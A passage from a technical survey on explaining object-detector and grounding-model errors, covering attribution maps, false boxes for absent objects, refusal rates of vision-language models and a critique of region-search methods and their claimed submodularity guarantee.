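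The surfboard maps are weak evidence that the leg attracted the edge of the box. Zhao and Chan found that, for correct detections, the maps for box edges mostly highlight the outer parts of the object. If the map for a right edge usually highlights whatever is near that edge, it will highlight a leg there whether the leg attracted the edge or the box ended there for some other reason. Painting over the leg would distinguish the two, since the leg can't be the cause if the edge stays in place.

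The bed is a stronger case because the two predictions concern the same object. The "bed" map highlighted the cushion, and the "bench" map highlighted only the frame. Since the maps differ, ODAM isn't simply highlighting the most conspicuous part of the bed for every label. The explanation is also plausible, because a long, low metal frame looks like a bench. But we don't know whether the "bench" box would disappear without the frame.

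For the motorcycle, Zhao and Chan concluded that the detector had combined features of the two parked motorcycles. With Grad-CAM, highlighted motorcycles would be very weak evidence for this, because its "motorcycle" map tends to highlight every motorcycle in the picture. ODAM separates objects better, but on correct detections in COCO, about 20% of the map's weight on objects still fell on objects other than the detected one. Some weight on the parked motorcycles could therefore be ordinary leakage. The wheel on the ground could also explain the detection, since it is a motorcycle part and much closer to the person.

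### Newer methods and better-chosen errors

Recent work has extended these maps to transformer detectors but has done little to test them on errors. *Explaining Object Detection Through Difference Map* (2025) tries to isolate the features that set one object apart from others in the same scene, for one-stage, two-stage and transformer detectors. This could help in cases like the motorcycle, where the evidence may come from a neighboring object.

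*EIVE* (Xiang, Li and Dai, 2026) builds its maps from attention weights instead of gradients. In DETR-family detectors, each box comes from a "query" that gathers information from the image, and attention weights determine how much it takes from each position. Producing a map takes under a tenth of a second on COCO. To find objects that the detector mislabelled, Xiang, Li and Dai took the best-fitting box for each annotated object and kept those with an IoU above 0.9 but the wrong class.

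Their examples include people labelled "bed", a chair labelled "couch" and a cup labelled "bowl". For the people, the model's attention had spread to pillows, a quilt and a wooden board. For the cup, it covered the general shape of the container but not the handle. Xiang and colleagues concluded that such errors often occur when the model attends too much to context or to parts that many classes share. They did not test this by removing the pillows or the quilt, and they calculated faithfulness scores only for correct detections.

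Unlike gradient maps, attention maps can also highlight regions that the model gathered information from but ignored in later layers. In an example from Zhao and Chan, DETR's attention for a remote control on a bed included much of the bed, but ODAM showed that the class score depended on less of the surroundings. Similarly, the pillows could have received attention without affecting the label.

Another problem with all these examples is that the researchers chose which errors to show. *Differences in Detection* (Theodoridis, Schilling and Maucher, 2026) offers a more systematic way to select them, which is to run two detectors on the same dataset and list the objects that only one of them found. Each listed object provides a success and a failure, and ODAM can then map both. The less accurate detector still found some objects that the other missed.

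The method can also compare one detector on clean and altered copies of the same images. When Theodoridis and colleagues added random noise to COCO photographs, the detector lost many objects but found some it had missed before. Because the copies differ only in the noise, we know that the noise caused these changes. The paper shows example maps but does not measure how well they explain the failures. The lists start from annotated objects, so they leave out boxes that the detector draws where there is no object.

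### When the detector returns no box

To map a missed object, Padmanabhan and colleagues take the closest box that the detector discarded and differentiate that box's score for the right class.

EfficientDet-D0 missed a motorcycle whose closest box had a "motorcycle" score of 0.13, below the threshold of 0.5. The map highlighted the fuel tank and the right throttle. With SSD512, an older one-stage detector, the closest boxes for a missed person and a missed motorcycle both scored highest for "background" and second highest for the correct class. That matches the most common cause of misses that Miller and colleagues found.

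Unlike D-RISE's map of the missed backpack, the raw box includes a score, which shows how close the detector came to reporting the motorcycle but does not explain why the score was low. Padmanabhan and colleagues write that the detector lacked sufficient evidence for the motorcycle, but this mostly restates that its score of 0.13 is below 0.5.

They also suggest that the model missed a couch, which had a score of 0.31, because a cat lying on it hid too much of it. However, the map highlighted the cat as well as the couch's surface. If highlighted areas raised the "couch" score, the cat helped raise it, perhaps because cats often lie on couches in the training images. The cat could have had both effects, adding useful context while hiding useful features. Editing the image to cover the cat with couch fabric would show which effect was larger.

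The choice of box can also change the map. A box that fits the couch well but has a "couch" score of 0.05 may give a different map from one that fits less well but scores 0.31. Sometimes no suitable box exists, as with some of the missed objects that Miller and colleagues traced. The closest box may then belong mainly to a neighboring object, and we would learn little about the missed one from its map.

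### Does the text weaken the gradient?

According to Chen and colleagues, the gradient maps for Grounding DINO are poor mainly because the model mixes image and text early, so the gradient reflects both. They inferred this from the low scores and did not run an experiment to isolate the effect of the text.

Some of their other results fit the explanation. They also tested ODAM and D-RISE on four detectors that take no text. These are the insertion scores for correct detections in COCO:

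| Detector | Uses text | ODAM | D-RISE | ODAM relative to D-RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | No | 0.607 | 0.676 | 90% |
| YOLOv3 | No | 0.733 | 0.752 | 97% |
| FCOS | No | 0.427 | 0.442 | 96% |
| SSD | No | 0.512 | 0.488 | 105% |
| Grounding DINO | Yes | 0.310 | 0.441 | 70% |

ODAM falls much further behind on Grounding DINO. But Grounding DINO is also the only transformer detector in the table, so the architecture could be responsible instead of the text.

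The results of Xiang and colleagues make that less likely. They tested both methods on DINO, the text-free transformer detector from which Grounding DINO takes its name and much of its design. On insertion scores for class confidence alone, ODAM reached 0.278 and D-RISE 0.246, compared with 0.366 and 0.508 for Grounding DINO. The comparison is imperfect because Xiang and colleagues gave D-RISE only 2,000 masks instead of the usual 5,000, which probably made its maps noisier.

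Differences in set-up can change these rankings considerably. On FCOS, Zhao and Chan found that ODAM outperformed D-RISE by 16%, whereas Chen and colleagues found that it did slightly worse. ODAM's results also depend on which layer it uses. The text explanation is therefore plausible but unproven.

A direct test would be to compute ODAM's map for Grounding DINO twice, once from a layer before the model mixes in the text and once from a layer after. In the later layer, the activations at each position depend partly on the words, so a high value may not mean that the image contains much evidence there. If the text is the problem, the earlier layer should give the better map, although earlier layers can give noisier maps for other reasons. A second test would be to shorten the prompt from all 80 COCO classes to one and check whether the maps improve.

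Chen and colleagues did not apply gradient methods to Florence-2 because it does not output confidence scores. In principle, one could instead differentiate the probability the model assigns to each location token.

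## Boxes drawn around objects that are not there

Models also draw boxes for things that the image does not contain. The detector with the planted dot did this when it reported a hydrant on empty background, and grounding models often do it when the text they receive matches nothing in the image.

### Text that matches nothing

Mumuni and Mumuni (2024), in *Segment Anything Model for automated image data annotation*, used Grounding DINO to label images automatically. Grounding DINO drew boxes in response to a short phrase, and a second model, the Segment Anything Model, outlined whatever each box contained. The researchers found a suitable phrase for each of six datasets, mostly medical and agricultural, by trial and error.

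Grounding DINO still returned many boxes when given phrases that described nothing in the images, such as "blue mask", "pink stain" and "straight edge". On photographs of coffee leaves, even the dummy text "lorem ipsum" produced several.

The false boxes were generally large, and a box around the entire image was often among the most confident. Mumuni and Mumuni plotted confidence against box size for brain scans, coffee leaves, chest X-rays and tomato seeds. In their plots, false boxes for absent targets tended to score higher than the correct boxes that a suitable phrase produced. They give no averages or rates, so we can't say how much higher. If the pattern holds, raising the confidence threshold would remove the correct boxes first.

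So they removed boxes by size instead. The Dice score in this table measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the traced outlines overlap with the true ones.

| Images | Phrase for the real target | Largest box kept (share of image) | Dice before | Dice after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | "dark lobe" | 45% | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Skin lesions | "brown patch" | 90% | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Plastic objects | "plastic" | 35% | 0.62 | 0.74 |
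| Coffee leaves with leaf miner damage | "brown spot" | 12% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| Tomato seeds | "brown seed" | 2% | 0.10 | 0.83 |

The improvement is largest for small targets. However, these phrases all matched something in the images, so the table shows that the filter removes extra boxes when the target is present. It does not show how often the filter would leave no box when the target is absent. The filter also requires someone to know roughly how large the target should be.

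Mumuni and Mumuni attribute the large boxes to the design of the task, which assumes that the target exists. If no small region fits the phrase, a box around everything is the most likely to contain the target. Another possible reason is that many of their images show one dominant subject, such as a leaf or a chest. A model biased toward conspicuous objects would draw large boxes on such images anyway. Testing the same phrases on cluttered street scenes would help distinguish the two explanations.

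### Why the best match wins when no match is right

Grounding DINO always starts from 900 candidates, even for a nonsense prompt. A candidate becomes a box if its score is high enough, and training may do little to keep scores low for such prompts.

The problem is clearest in models that learn by ranking. A common training loss for choosing among candidate boxes is

L = −log( exp(s_right) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) )

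where sⱼ is the score of candidate j and s_right is the score of the correct one. Suppose the correct box scores 3 and two others score 1 and 0. The fraction is then 0.84. If we subtract 5 from every score, it is still 0.84. The loss depends only on the differences between scores within an image, so it never teaches the model what score a match should have. When nothing matches, one candidate still comes first, and its score may be as high as that of a real match.

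Grounding DINO scores each box separately, so it can in principle learn to give every box a low score when the named object is absent. Training prompts that list many class names provide some examples of absent objects, because most of the classes are absent from any one photograph. Captions and referring expressions provide far fewer, since they nearly always describe something in the picture.

Models that write their boxes as text have a similar problem. Yang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching MLLMs to Say No*, point out that if every training query has a matching object, a random box is occasionally right but the answer "none" never is. Let q be the probability that the object is in the image, and r the probability that the model boxes it correctly if it is. If a right answer scores one point and a wrong one zero, drawing a box scores q × r on average, and refusing scores 1 − q.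 When q is 1 throughout training, refusing scores zero, so the best policy is to draw a box every time.

Fine-tuning can make a model more prone to detecting objects that are not there. *SAM3-LoRA* (2026) adapts a text-prompted segmentation model to find structural defects. When every training prompt matched something in the image, the model became more accurate on the trained categories, but it began to select the same region for different prompts. The remedy was to add training prompts for absent things, with an empty output as the correct answer.

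### What a map of a false box could show

A false box still gives the methods described so far a prediction to explain, so any of them can map it. Suppose Grounding DINO draws a box around a coffee leaf for the phrase "blue mask", and the map highlights the leaf's outline. This would show that the outline supports the box, but not whether the words "blue mask" had anything to do with it. To check, we could repeat the mapping with several unrelated phrases. If the maps are nearly the same, the box depends mostly on the leaf being conspicuous.

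Boxes around the whole image are especially hard to map with random masks. If the model returns such a box for almost any masked version of the image, D-RISE will give all the masks nearly the same weight, and the map will mostly show noise, as it can for missed objects.

Location metrics and difference maps can't be used when a model draws a box around an object that isn't there, because there is no real object or true target to compare with. The deletion test still works because the false box has a score that can fall, but a good result only confirms that the map shows what supported the box.

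What should have stopped the model is usually the absence of something, such as the color blue, which no map can highlight. (It is also possible to map an absent word without any box, which a later section covers.)

### Normal-looking maps in driving scenes

The best evidence on whether maps of false boxes look unusual comes from detectors that draw three-dimensional boxes in the clouds of points recorded by laser scanners on cars. *FFAM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method to map which points support a box. The method breaks the detector's internal features into 64 recurring patterns and adds up how strongly each location shows them. It then multiplies this sum by the size of the gradient for the chosen box, which picks out the locations that matter for that box.

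They applied it to SECOND, a one-stage detector, on KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes with labelled cars, pedestrians and cyclists. They computed average maps for true positives and for false positives, and the two looked similar. They concluded that the detector draws a false box because it finds a pattern like that of a real object.

This is plausible, but the maps could also look alike because of how Liu and colleagues define a false positive. They count a box as one if it has the wrong class or overlaps too little with the true box. For a car box to count as correct, its IoU must exceed 0.7. A box around a real car with an IoU of 0.6 is therefore a false positive, and we would expect its map to look like that of a car. The paper does not show separate maps for boxes with no object in them.

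The method also rescales both parts of the map before multiplying them, which removes information about their overall strength. For cars, the detector relies mostly on points at the four corners. If a bush produces weak evidence at the same four places, its map could look just like a car's. The paper's faithfulness scores cover only well-detected objects, so we don't know how faithful the maps of false positives are.

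Even a perfectly faithful map of a false detection could look normal, because it shows the evidence that supported the box, and that evidence may resemble a real car. We can only recognize the error by checking whether a car was there.

The false positives did differ from the true ones in their input data. Their point density was about a third as high, with more stray points around them. This is probably the more useful finding for a developer, but anyone could have found it without computing a map, by counting the points in correct and incorrect boxes.

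It is also only a correlation. Distant objects return fewer points and may be harder to detect for other reasons. One test would be to thin out the points in whole scenes and see whether the detector draws more false boxes.

The ratio of cars to pedestrians to cyclists was 36:5:2 among the detector's true positives and 13:8:2 among its false positives. The number of false boxes per correct box was therefore over four times as high for pedestrians as for cars, even though car boxes had to meet a stricter overlap threshold to count as correct.

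### A bench that nobody labelled

Some detections counted as false positives may be correct. In their D-CLOSE paper, Truong and colleagues include a case in which YOLOX detected a "bench" that had no label in COCO. The map highlighted mostly the ground, not the wooden planks. The paper first describes this as the model predicting an object that does not exist, but then lists it as an object "not labeled as ground truth", which is a different claim. If the planks are part of a bench, the detector was right and the annotators missed the bench.

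If the map highlights a patch of ground, the detector may have predicted a bench that isn't there based on the surroundings, or it may have found a real bench partly through context, as with the faucet above the sink. Someone has to look at the photograph to tell which. Covering the planks in one copy of the photograph and the ground in another would then show which of them the "bench" box depended on.

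Truong and colleagues do not say how often an apparent false positive is really a missing label, and no single figure would apply to every detector. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 real objects and annotators missed 50 of them.

| | Weaker detector | Stronger detector |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real objects found | 80% | 90% |
| Unlabelled objects found | 40 | 45 |
| Boxes with no object in them | 200 | 30 |
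| Apparent false positives | 240 | 75 |
| Share that are missing labels | 17% | 60% |

In this invented example, the annotations are the same, but missing labels account for most of the stronger detector's apparent errors. If real objects score higher than nonexistent ones, the share of errors due to missing labels also tends to rise with the confidence threshold. So it is worth checking the label before trying to explain a good detector's confident false positive.

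Researchers often create absent-object prompts by pairing a description with a different image, but that image may also fit the description. *Where Does Proposal Selection Fail?* (Ma, Yan and Wu, 2026) found that this happened for a third of the swapped requests in a small set that tests reasoning. The set includes requests based on what an object is for or what a person is not wearing, which many images could satisfy.

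### Letting the model answer "nothing matches"

One way to reduce false boxes is to add a component that determines whether to return a box. *HKVLM* (Ma, 2027) combines Grounding DINO, which proposes 300 boxes, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model that processes the image and the request. Ma trained a small network to choose a box, and a verification head to estimate whether the requested object is in the image. The system returns the box only if both the match score and the verification score are high enough.

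Ma tested it on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether particular objects appear in photographs. Half of the objects are absent. POPE has three versions, in which the absent objects are chosen at random, because they are common, or because they often appear alongside the visible objects (the "adversarial" version). Without the verification training, the system returned a box for 59–67% of absent objects. With it, the rate was 14% on the random version, 29% on the common version and 42% on the adversarial version. On ordinary referring expressions, verification lowered accuracy by 0.02 to 0.05, for example from 0.45 to 0.40 on RefCOCO.

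The two results use different thresholds, so together they don't show that a large benefit comes with only a small drawback. Ma tuned the thresholds on POPE for the first result and kept them fixed for the second. We can calculate from the published figures that the fixed thresholds would give a box for only about 39% of the objects present in the random version of POPE, compared with 88% after tuning.

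The results also depend on which absent-object examples the head learned from. These are the figures for the adversarial version (the last column is calculated from the published accuracy):

| Absent-object examples in training | Absent objects given a box | Present objects given a box |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 59% |
| Descriptions from other images | 42% | 88% |
| Absent categories | 3% | 5% |
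| Descriptions with an altered relation | 1% | 21% |
| A mixture | 12% | 62% |

Two of these versions almost never draw a false box, but only because they rarely draw any box.

Ma, Yan and Wu's follow-up, published in November 2026, examined what the verification head had learned. The head receives information about both the request and the chosen region, but it worked just as well with the request information alone. That information comes from the vision-language model after it has processed the image. The head therefore mostly relied on whether the model had registered the object as present, not on the contents of the box.

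Asking the vision-language model whether the object was there often worked better than using the verification head. The model's yes/no answers rejected 87–91% of descriptions with altered attributes, while the head rejected 33–38%. The head did better only on descriptions from other images, the kind it had been trained on. Yet when Ma and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL for a box, it refused only 17% of the descriptions from other images. The model evidently had information about an object's absence that it did not use when asked for a location.

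*SAM 3* (2025) describes a segmentation model in which a presence score estimates whether the requested concept is anywhere in the image, and other parts of the model locate it. This separation improved performance considerably, but it can cause the model to miss objects that are there. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) reports that the model can locate some camouflaged objects while its low presence score suppresses the detection.

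A presence score also gives attribution methods a new output to explain. For a false box, we could map which parts of the image raised the presence score. That map comes closer to explaining why the model drew a box at all than an attribution map for the box itself does.

### How often current models draw a false box

When asked to draw a box around an object that isn't in the image, recent models range from almost never refusing to, in a small test, refusing every time. The results depend heavily on how the description fails to match the image.

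| Model | Why nothing matches | Correctly refused | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | No such object in the image (gRefCOCO) | 3–6% | Yang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Same | 70–77% | Yang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Same | 57–66% | Yang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Description from another image | 17% | Ma and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Same | 66% | Ma and colleagues |

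The remaining answers are mostly false boxes. Qwen3-VL is much better than its predecessor, but its largest version refuses less often here than its smallest, so size alone does not solve the problem.

Subtle mismatches between a description and an image are harder for models to catch. *GroundingME* (Li, Li et al., 2025) tested 25 models on 201 descriptions, each with deliberate errors in details such as clothing or text. Most models, including all six sizes of Qwen3-VL, refused none. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused 7%. The tested models are over a year old, so newer ones may do better.

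In one example, the description mentions a child in a long-sleeved shirt and black pants, but the only similar child in the image wears short sleeves and blue shorts. Li and colleagues sampled several answers from a version of Qwen3-VL that writes out its reasoning. One answer listed the mismatches and correctly returned no box. Another also listed them, but suggested the description might be mistaken and boxed the child anyway. An attribution map of that box would probably highlight the child, but it would not show that the model had detected the mismatched clothes.

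A newer model did well on an easier test. *Beyond Answering* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B returned no box for any of the 13 absent objects it was asked to find. With so few queries, its true rate of false boxes could still be about 20%. But it also returned no box for 11 of the 37 objects that were present. A version trained to return boxes more consistently found all 37, but drew boxes for 2 of the 13 absent objects.

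Training on absent objects can easily make a model refuse too often. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on equal numbers of present and absent objects, refusals of absent objects rose from 5% to 95%, but correct boxes for present objects fell from 74% to 30%. The earlier calculation helps explain why. If the model would box a present object correctly 75% of the time, refusing scores higher on average than drawing a box whenever the object has less than a 57% chance of being present.

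Yang and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning with a penalty of one point for refusing when the object is present. In the same calculation, this lowers the break-even point to 36%. Together with other changes, this training gave 61% correct refusals and 70% correct boxes. As we would expect, removing only the penalty from an earlier stage of the training raised refusals of absent objects from 60% to 70% and lowered correct boxes from 69% to 64%.

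The ability to refuse descriptions that match nothing in the image also transfers poorly to harder images. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on RefCOCOg descriptions, some of them altered so that nothing matched. The model then refused 84–97% of new altered descriptions, depending on the training mixture, up from 31% before fine-tuning. On their own benchmark, which has harder images, refusals rose from zero to at most 28%, while accuracy on objects that were present fell from 39% to 33% or less.

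## Region search on Grounding DINO: which parts of the image block the right answer

When a model mislabels or misses an object, something else in the image may have interfered. Chen and colleagues built Visual Precision Search, a form of region search, partly to find such interference. They applied it to more than a thousand Grounding DINO errors and measured how often hiding part of the image corrected the model's answer, whereas earlier work on errors had mostly interpreted individual maps.

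Because the target is always the true box and label, the search asks what would have let the model answer correctly.

### How the search ranks regions

The method first cuts the image into about 100 patches with SLICO, an algorithm that groups neighboring pixels of similar color. To score a set of patches S, it runs the model twice. The first run shows only the patches in S, with everything else black, and gives the clue score:

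clue(S) = the highest value of IoU × confidence in the target label, over all candidate boxes

The IoU here is with the target box. The second run does the opposite, hiding S and showing the rest of the image:

collaboration(S) = 1 − the same highest value, for the rest of the image

The collaboration score is high when the model can no longer find the target without S. The total score F(S) is the sum of the two scores. At each step, the greedy search adds the patch that gives the highest F, and it never removes a patch it has added.

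Both parts of the score are useful. On correct COCO detections, the clue score alone gave an insertion score of 0.537 and a deletion score of 0.080. The collaboration score alone gave 0.363 and 0.038, and the two together gave 0.546 and 0.038.

Including candidate boxes with low confidence also helps. When Chen and colleagues ignored boxes below 0.35, the insertion score fell from 0.546 to 0.486. The effect could be larger for missed objects, whose boxes may all be below the threshold.

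In an invented example, a photograph with only five patches shows a teddy bear on a patterned rug. The model draws an accurate box around the bear but labels it "dog". On the full photograph, the box has an IoU of 0.9 with the true box and a confidence of 0.2 for "teddy bear", so the target scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. With the rug hidden, the confidence rises to 0.55 and the target scores 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495.

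| Patch added | Target's score, visible patches only | Target's score, remaining patches only | F | Value on the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 0.18 | 0.82 | |
| Bear's head | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.10 | 1 |
| Bear's body | 0.42 | 0.02 | 1.40 | 0.55 |
| Bear's legs | 0.495 | 0.02 | 1.475 | 0.44 |
| Wall | 0.495 | 0.02 | 1.475 | 0.44 |
| Rug | 0.18 | 0 | 1.18 | 0 |

The rug is added last and lowers the target's score from 0.495 to 0.18, so the rug is an obstacle to the right answer.

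To turn the ranking into a map, the method gives the first patch an arbitrary value. Each later patch gets the previous patch's value minus the absolute change in F. The method then rescales the values, here to between 0 and 1.

The order of the patches is more informative than their colors. The wall made no difference to F, yet it gets the same value as the legs, because a patch that barely changes F gets almost the same value as the one before it. The body's value is far below the head's because the body raised F by 0.30. When using such a map to diagnose an error, it helps to look at the curve of the target's score as well.

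### Results on more than a thousand errors

From COCO, Chen and colleagues randomly sampled five correct detections, three misclassifications and three missed objects per class. From the LVIS dataset, they used only the 337 rare classes out of 1,203, each of which appears in at most ten images. These classes yielded 165 correct detections, 152 misclassifications and 534 missed objects. From RefCOCO, they took 500 correct groundings and 200 in which the model had boxed the wrong object.

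| Samples | D-RISE, insertion | Region search, insertion | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, correct | 0.441 | 0.546 | 24% |
| COCO, misclassified | 0.217 | 0.336 | 55% |
| COCO, missed | 0.154 | 0.210 | 37% |
| RefCOCO, correct | 0.618 | 0.742 | 20% |
| RefCOCO, wrong object | 0.349 | 0.498 | 43% |
| LVIS, correct | 0.281 | 0.370 | 32% |
| LVIS, misclassified | 0.125 | 0.178 | 43% |
| LVIS, missed | 0.070 | 0.116 | 64% |

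Region search did better on every type of sample, and its relative advantage was larger on errors. Its insertion scores were lower on errors than on correct detections, but scores for the two groups are not comparable, so the lower scores don't mean the maps are worse.

Chen and colleagues also introduced a measure for failures, the explaining success rate. A failed sample counts as a success if the model, shown only some highly ranked regions, returns a box with an IoU above 0.5 and a confidence in the right label above the model's default threshold. They confine the search to "a limited region" of the image but do not give its size.

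| Errors | Grad-CAM | D-RISE | Region search |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, misclassified | 38.4% | 50.3% | 69.7% |
| COCO, missed | 16.4% | 26.9% | 41.3% |
| LVIS, misclassified | 12.5% | 29.0% | 53.3% |
| LVIS, missed | 5.4% | 18.7% | 30.2% |

*PhaseWin* reprints these results but gives 43.29% instead of 53.29% for region search on the LVIS misclassifications, which is almost certainly a misprint. With 152 samples, 81 successes give 53.29%, but no whole number of successes gives 43.29%. The original text also reports an improvement of 24.34 percentage points over D-RISE, which is consistent only with 53.29%.

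### Does a success reveal the cause?

If the model recognizes the teddy bear when the rug is hidden, then hiding the rug is sufficient to correct the error, but the rug isn't necessarily the only cause, or even the main one. Hiding a lamp in the background might also have corrected the error, and so might a sharper photograph or more teddy bears in the training data.

Chen and colleagues are more confident than this. They color some regions of each map cyan, describe them as responsible for the error, and conclude that background around the object interferes with classification. They are more cautious about missed objects, suggesting that the model may have struggled to distinguish a bear from similar objects, and that the surroundings may have affected detection in a scene with a corkboard.

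A success also doesn't isolate the suspected region, because when the target's score peaks, every patch the search has not yet added is black, including patches that made no difference. In the teddy bear example, the score first reaches its peak after three patches, when both the wall and the rug are still hidden. Only the later steps show that the rug was the problem.

It would be more direct to hide only the suspected region in the otherwise complete photograph, then hide a different region of the same size for comparison. The search already does something close to this. To choose its first patch, it has to calculate the collaboration score of every patch, which means hiding each one on its own. Those 100 results show which single patch most raises the right answer's score when hidden, but Chen and colleagues do not report them. (They might miss a large rug, since hiding one small piece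 of it may change little.)

Blacking out the rest of the image may also help the model by giving the object a sharp outline. The patches follow visible edges, so those that cover an object show it cut out against black, which could make it easier to recognize or box regardless of what was in the background. If the right answer also returned when the hidden patches were blurred or filled with a plausible plain floor, we could be more confident that the rug's pattern caused the error.

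The comparison with D-RISE has a different weakness in that the measure favors region search. The insertion curve plots the clue score, as the formulas in the supplement by Chen and colleagues show. Region search chose its ranking by maximizing the clue score plus the collaboration score, while D-RISE optimizes neither. Region search also had an advantage because the test hid regions with black, as the search did.

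The result shows that a few regions are enough for the model to produce the right answer. But a higher insertion score doesn't mean that the map is better at identifying what went wrong on the full image. A fairer comparison would use a measure that none of the methods had optimized, such as the target's score when regions are masked with blur instead of black.

#### How often would any map succeed?

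Grad-CAM's maps led to the right answer for 38% of the COCO misclassifications, even though the maps' insertion score was only 0.109. This suggests that many of these errors are easy to correct by hiding parts of the image almost arbitrarily. If the test checks the model's output after each added patch, each map has many chances to produce the right answer.

The success rate also does not closely follow the insertion score. D-HSIC, another method based on random masks, had a much higher insertion score than Grad-CAM on the same errors (0.177), but its success rate was lower, at 34.6%.

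Neither the paper nor its supplement compares region search with the obvious baseline of revealing the same patches in random order. If random orders succeeded on 35% of the misclassifications, region search's 69.7% would still be a large improvement, but about half of its successes would be cases where a random order would probably work too.

Two other baselines would be useful. The first shows the model only the inside of the true box. The search uses the location of that box, so it may often succeed just by removing all the context. A simple crop would then work as well, and the result would not identify any particular distraction. The second runs the search for a plainly wrong label, such as "toaster" for the teddy bear. If the search can often find patches that push "toaster" above the threshold, then a success with "teddy bear" is weak evidence about the original error.

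Success rates on misclassified samples also rose when Chen and colleagues cut the images into more patches. They take this as a sign that finer patches give more faithful results. That may be right, but more patches also give the search more combinations to try. Comparing with the same baselines would show how much of the rise comes from the extra combinations.

Without deletion scores for failures, there is little evidence on whether the highlighted regions are necessary for the right answer. One test would be to start from the partial image where the target's score peaked and remove the highest-ranked regions.

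#### Wrong labels and missed objects

Every method succeeded more often on misclassified objects than on missed ones. On COCO, region search succeeded for 70% of misclassified objects and 41% of missed ones. Hiding parts of the image seems to help more when the model has found an object but named it wrongly.

That is plausible, since Miller and colleagues found that the classifiers in two other detectors had scored most missed objects as background. If an object is small, dark or oddly angled, removing its surroundings may not supply the missing evidence. For 59% of the missed COCO objects, region search found no partial image that worked, though a greedy search can overlook combinations that would have. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that low confidence can come from the model's own features as well as from distractions in the image, but their method can only find the distractions.

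The two groups are not perfectly comparable, however, because "missed" here includes objects with a badly placed box.

### When the model boxes the wrong person

With referring expressions, hiding the wrong object can correct the error for a trivial reason. The model returns its highest-scoring box, so if the wrong person is black, a box on that person is unlikely to win. This is true even if the wrong person had no effect on how the model scored the right one. Here is an invented example:

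| | Right person's score | Wrong person's score |
|---|---|---|
| Full image | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Wrong person hidden, if the two only competed | 0.45 | None |
| Wrong person hidden, if one interfered with the other | 0.70 | None |

The model boxes the right person in both of the last two rows, but the presence of the wrong person had made the right one harder to recognize only in the last row.

Chen and colleagues favor interference as the explanation. They write that other objects in the scene become "entangled with the text", and that removing them clarifies the result. Their clue score could test this, because it follows the box on the right person whether or not another box scores higher. Removing the other objects would raise the score if they interfere and leave it unchanged if they only compete.

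On the 200 wrong groundings, the right box's highest confidence along the ranking averaged 0.70, compared with 0.61 for D-RISE's ranking. The paper does not give the average on the full images, so we can't tell how much the confidence increased. A high score also doesn't guarantee that the right box would outscore the wrong one if the wrong person were still partly visible.

The wording of the description can also change the map. Chen and colleagues mapped the same person under two descriptions, "blue guy" and "right person". The important regions were similar, but for "blue guy" a nearby person in white contributed less than the background did, while for "right person" the map highlighted only the correct person. The grounding was correct in this example, but the same comparison could be useful for errors. If the model fails on one description of a person and succeeds on another, the two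 maps might show which distraction depends on the wording.

### A guarantee that does not hold

Greedy search is guaranteed to pick a set of k items that reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible score for k items if the score meets two conditions. Adding an item must never lower the score, and the score must have diminishing returns (be "submodular"), so that an item adds less the more items are already there.

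Chen and colleagues claim that F meets both conditions, and they credit much of their method's performance to this. Their proof assumes that each added patch contributes positively to the target. That assumption is a poor fit for explaining errors, where the goal is to find patches that contribute negatively. In the teddy bear example, adding the rug lowers F from 1.475 to 1.18. Chen and colleagues themselves write in their supplement that revealing more regions may lower the score, especially when the model's answer was wrong.

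*PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) repeats the guarantee for a faster version of the search, but notes that the score is "not strictly monotonic submodular". The expanded 2026 version, *PhaseWin*, drops the guarantee and proves that F can have diminishing returns only in a degenerate case.

The problem comes from the symmetry of F. Hiding S is the same as showing everything else, so the two runs for S are also the two runs for the rest of the image, in reverse order. When we add the two values of F, the model's scores cancel out:

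F(S) + F(rest) = 2

*PhaseWin* uses a slightly different constant, but the argument is the same. In the example, the rug alone has an F of 0.02 + (1 − 0.495) = 0.525, everything except the rug has an F of 1.475, and the two values sum to 2.

This means a patch changes F by the same amount whether the search adds it first or last. Adding the rug lowers F by 0.295 in both cases, from 0.82 to 0.525 when it is added first and from 1.475 to 1.18 when it is added last. With diminishing returns, a patch's contribution can only shrink or stay the same as other patches are added, so a contribution that is the same at the start and the end must be the same throughout.

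*PhaseWin* reaches this conclusion slightly differently, by showing that if F has diminishing returns, it must also have increasing returns. Either way, F would have to be additive, with each patch contributing a fixed amount whatever else is visible. We could then score each patch once and sort the patches by score, without a search.

Real models do not behave like that. An eye and a muzzle may add little to the score separately but a lot together, while two wheels may be partly redundant. On one example image, *PhaseWin* shows the target's score rising in mostly shrinking steps for Grounding DINO but in growing steps for Florence-2. A greedy search would produce shrinking steps under diminishing returns.

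The measured scores and success rates do not depend on the theorem, so they remain valid. Even a valid guarantee would have shown only that the search finds sets with a high F, not that those sets explain the error.

### A faster search, and what replaces the guarantee

With 100 patches, the full search scores 100 sets to choose the first patch, 99 to choose the second, and so on, for 5,050 in total. Each takes two model runs, which makes 10,100 runs per map. Doubling the number of patches roughly quadruples the cost. The PhaseWin algorithm keeps the same score F but avoids rescoring every remaining patch at every step. It works in phases:

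1. Score all remaining patches and add the best one, called the anchor.
2. Compare the gain of each other patch with the anchor's gain. Keep those above a certain fraction of it, discard those below a much smaller fraction, and leave the rest for the next phase.
3. Take the most promising of the kept patches (up to 32 when the image has 100) and recalculate the gains of some of them, since these may have changed.
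4. Add good patches or postpone them, and end the phase when a recalculated gain is too small.

Suppose the anchor's gain is 0.20, and we keep patches with at least half that gain (0.10) and discard those with at most a twentieth of it (0.01), where both fractions are invented for illustration. A patch with a gain of 0.12 stays in the phase, one with 0.06 is deferred, and one with 0.004 is discarded.

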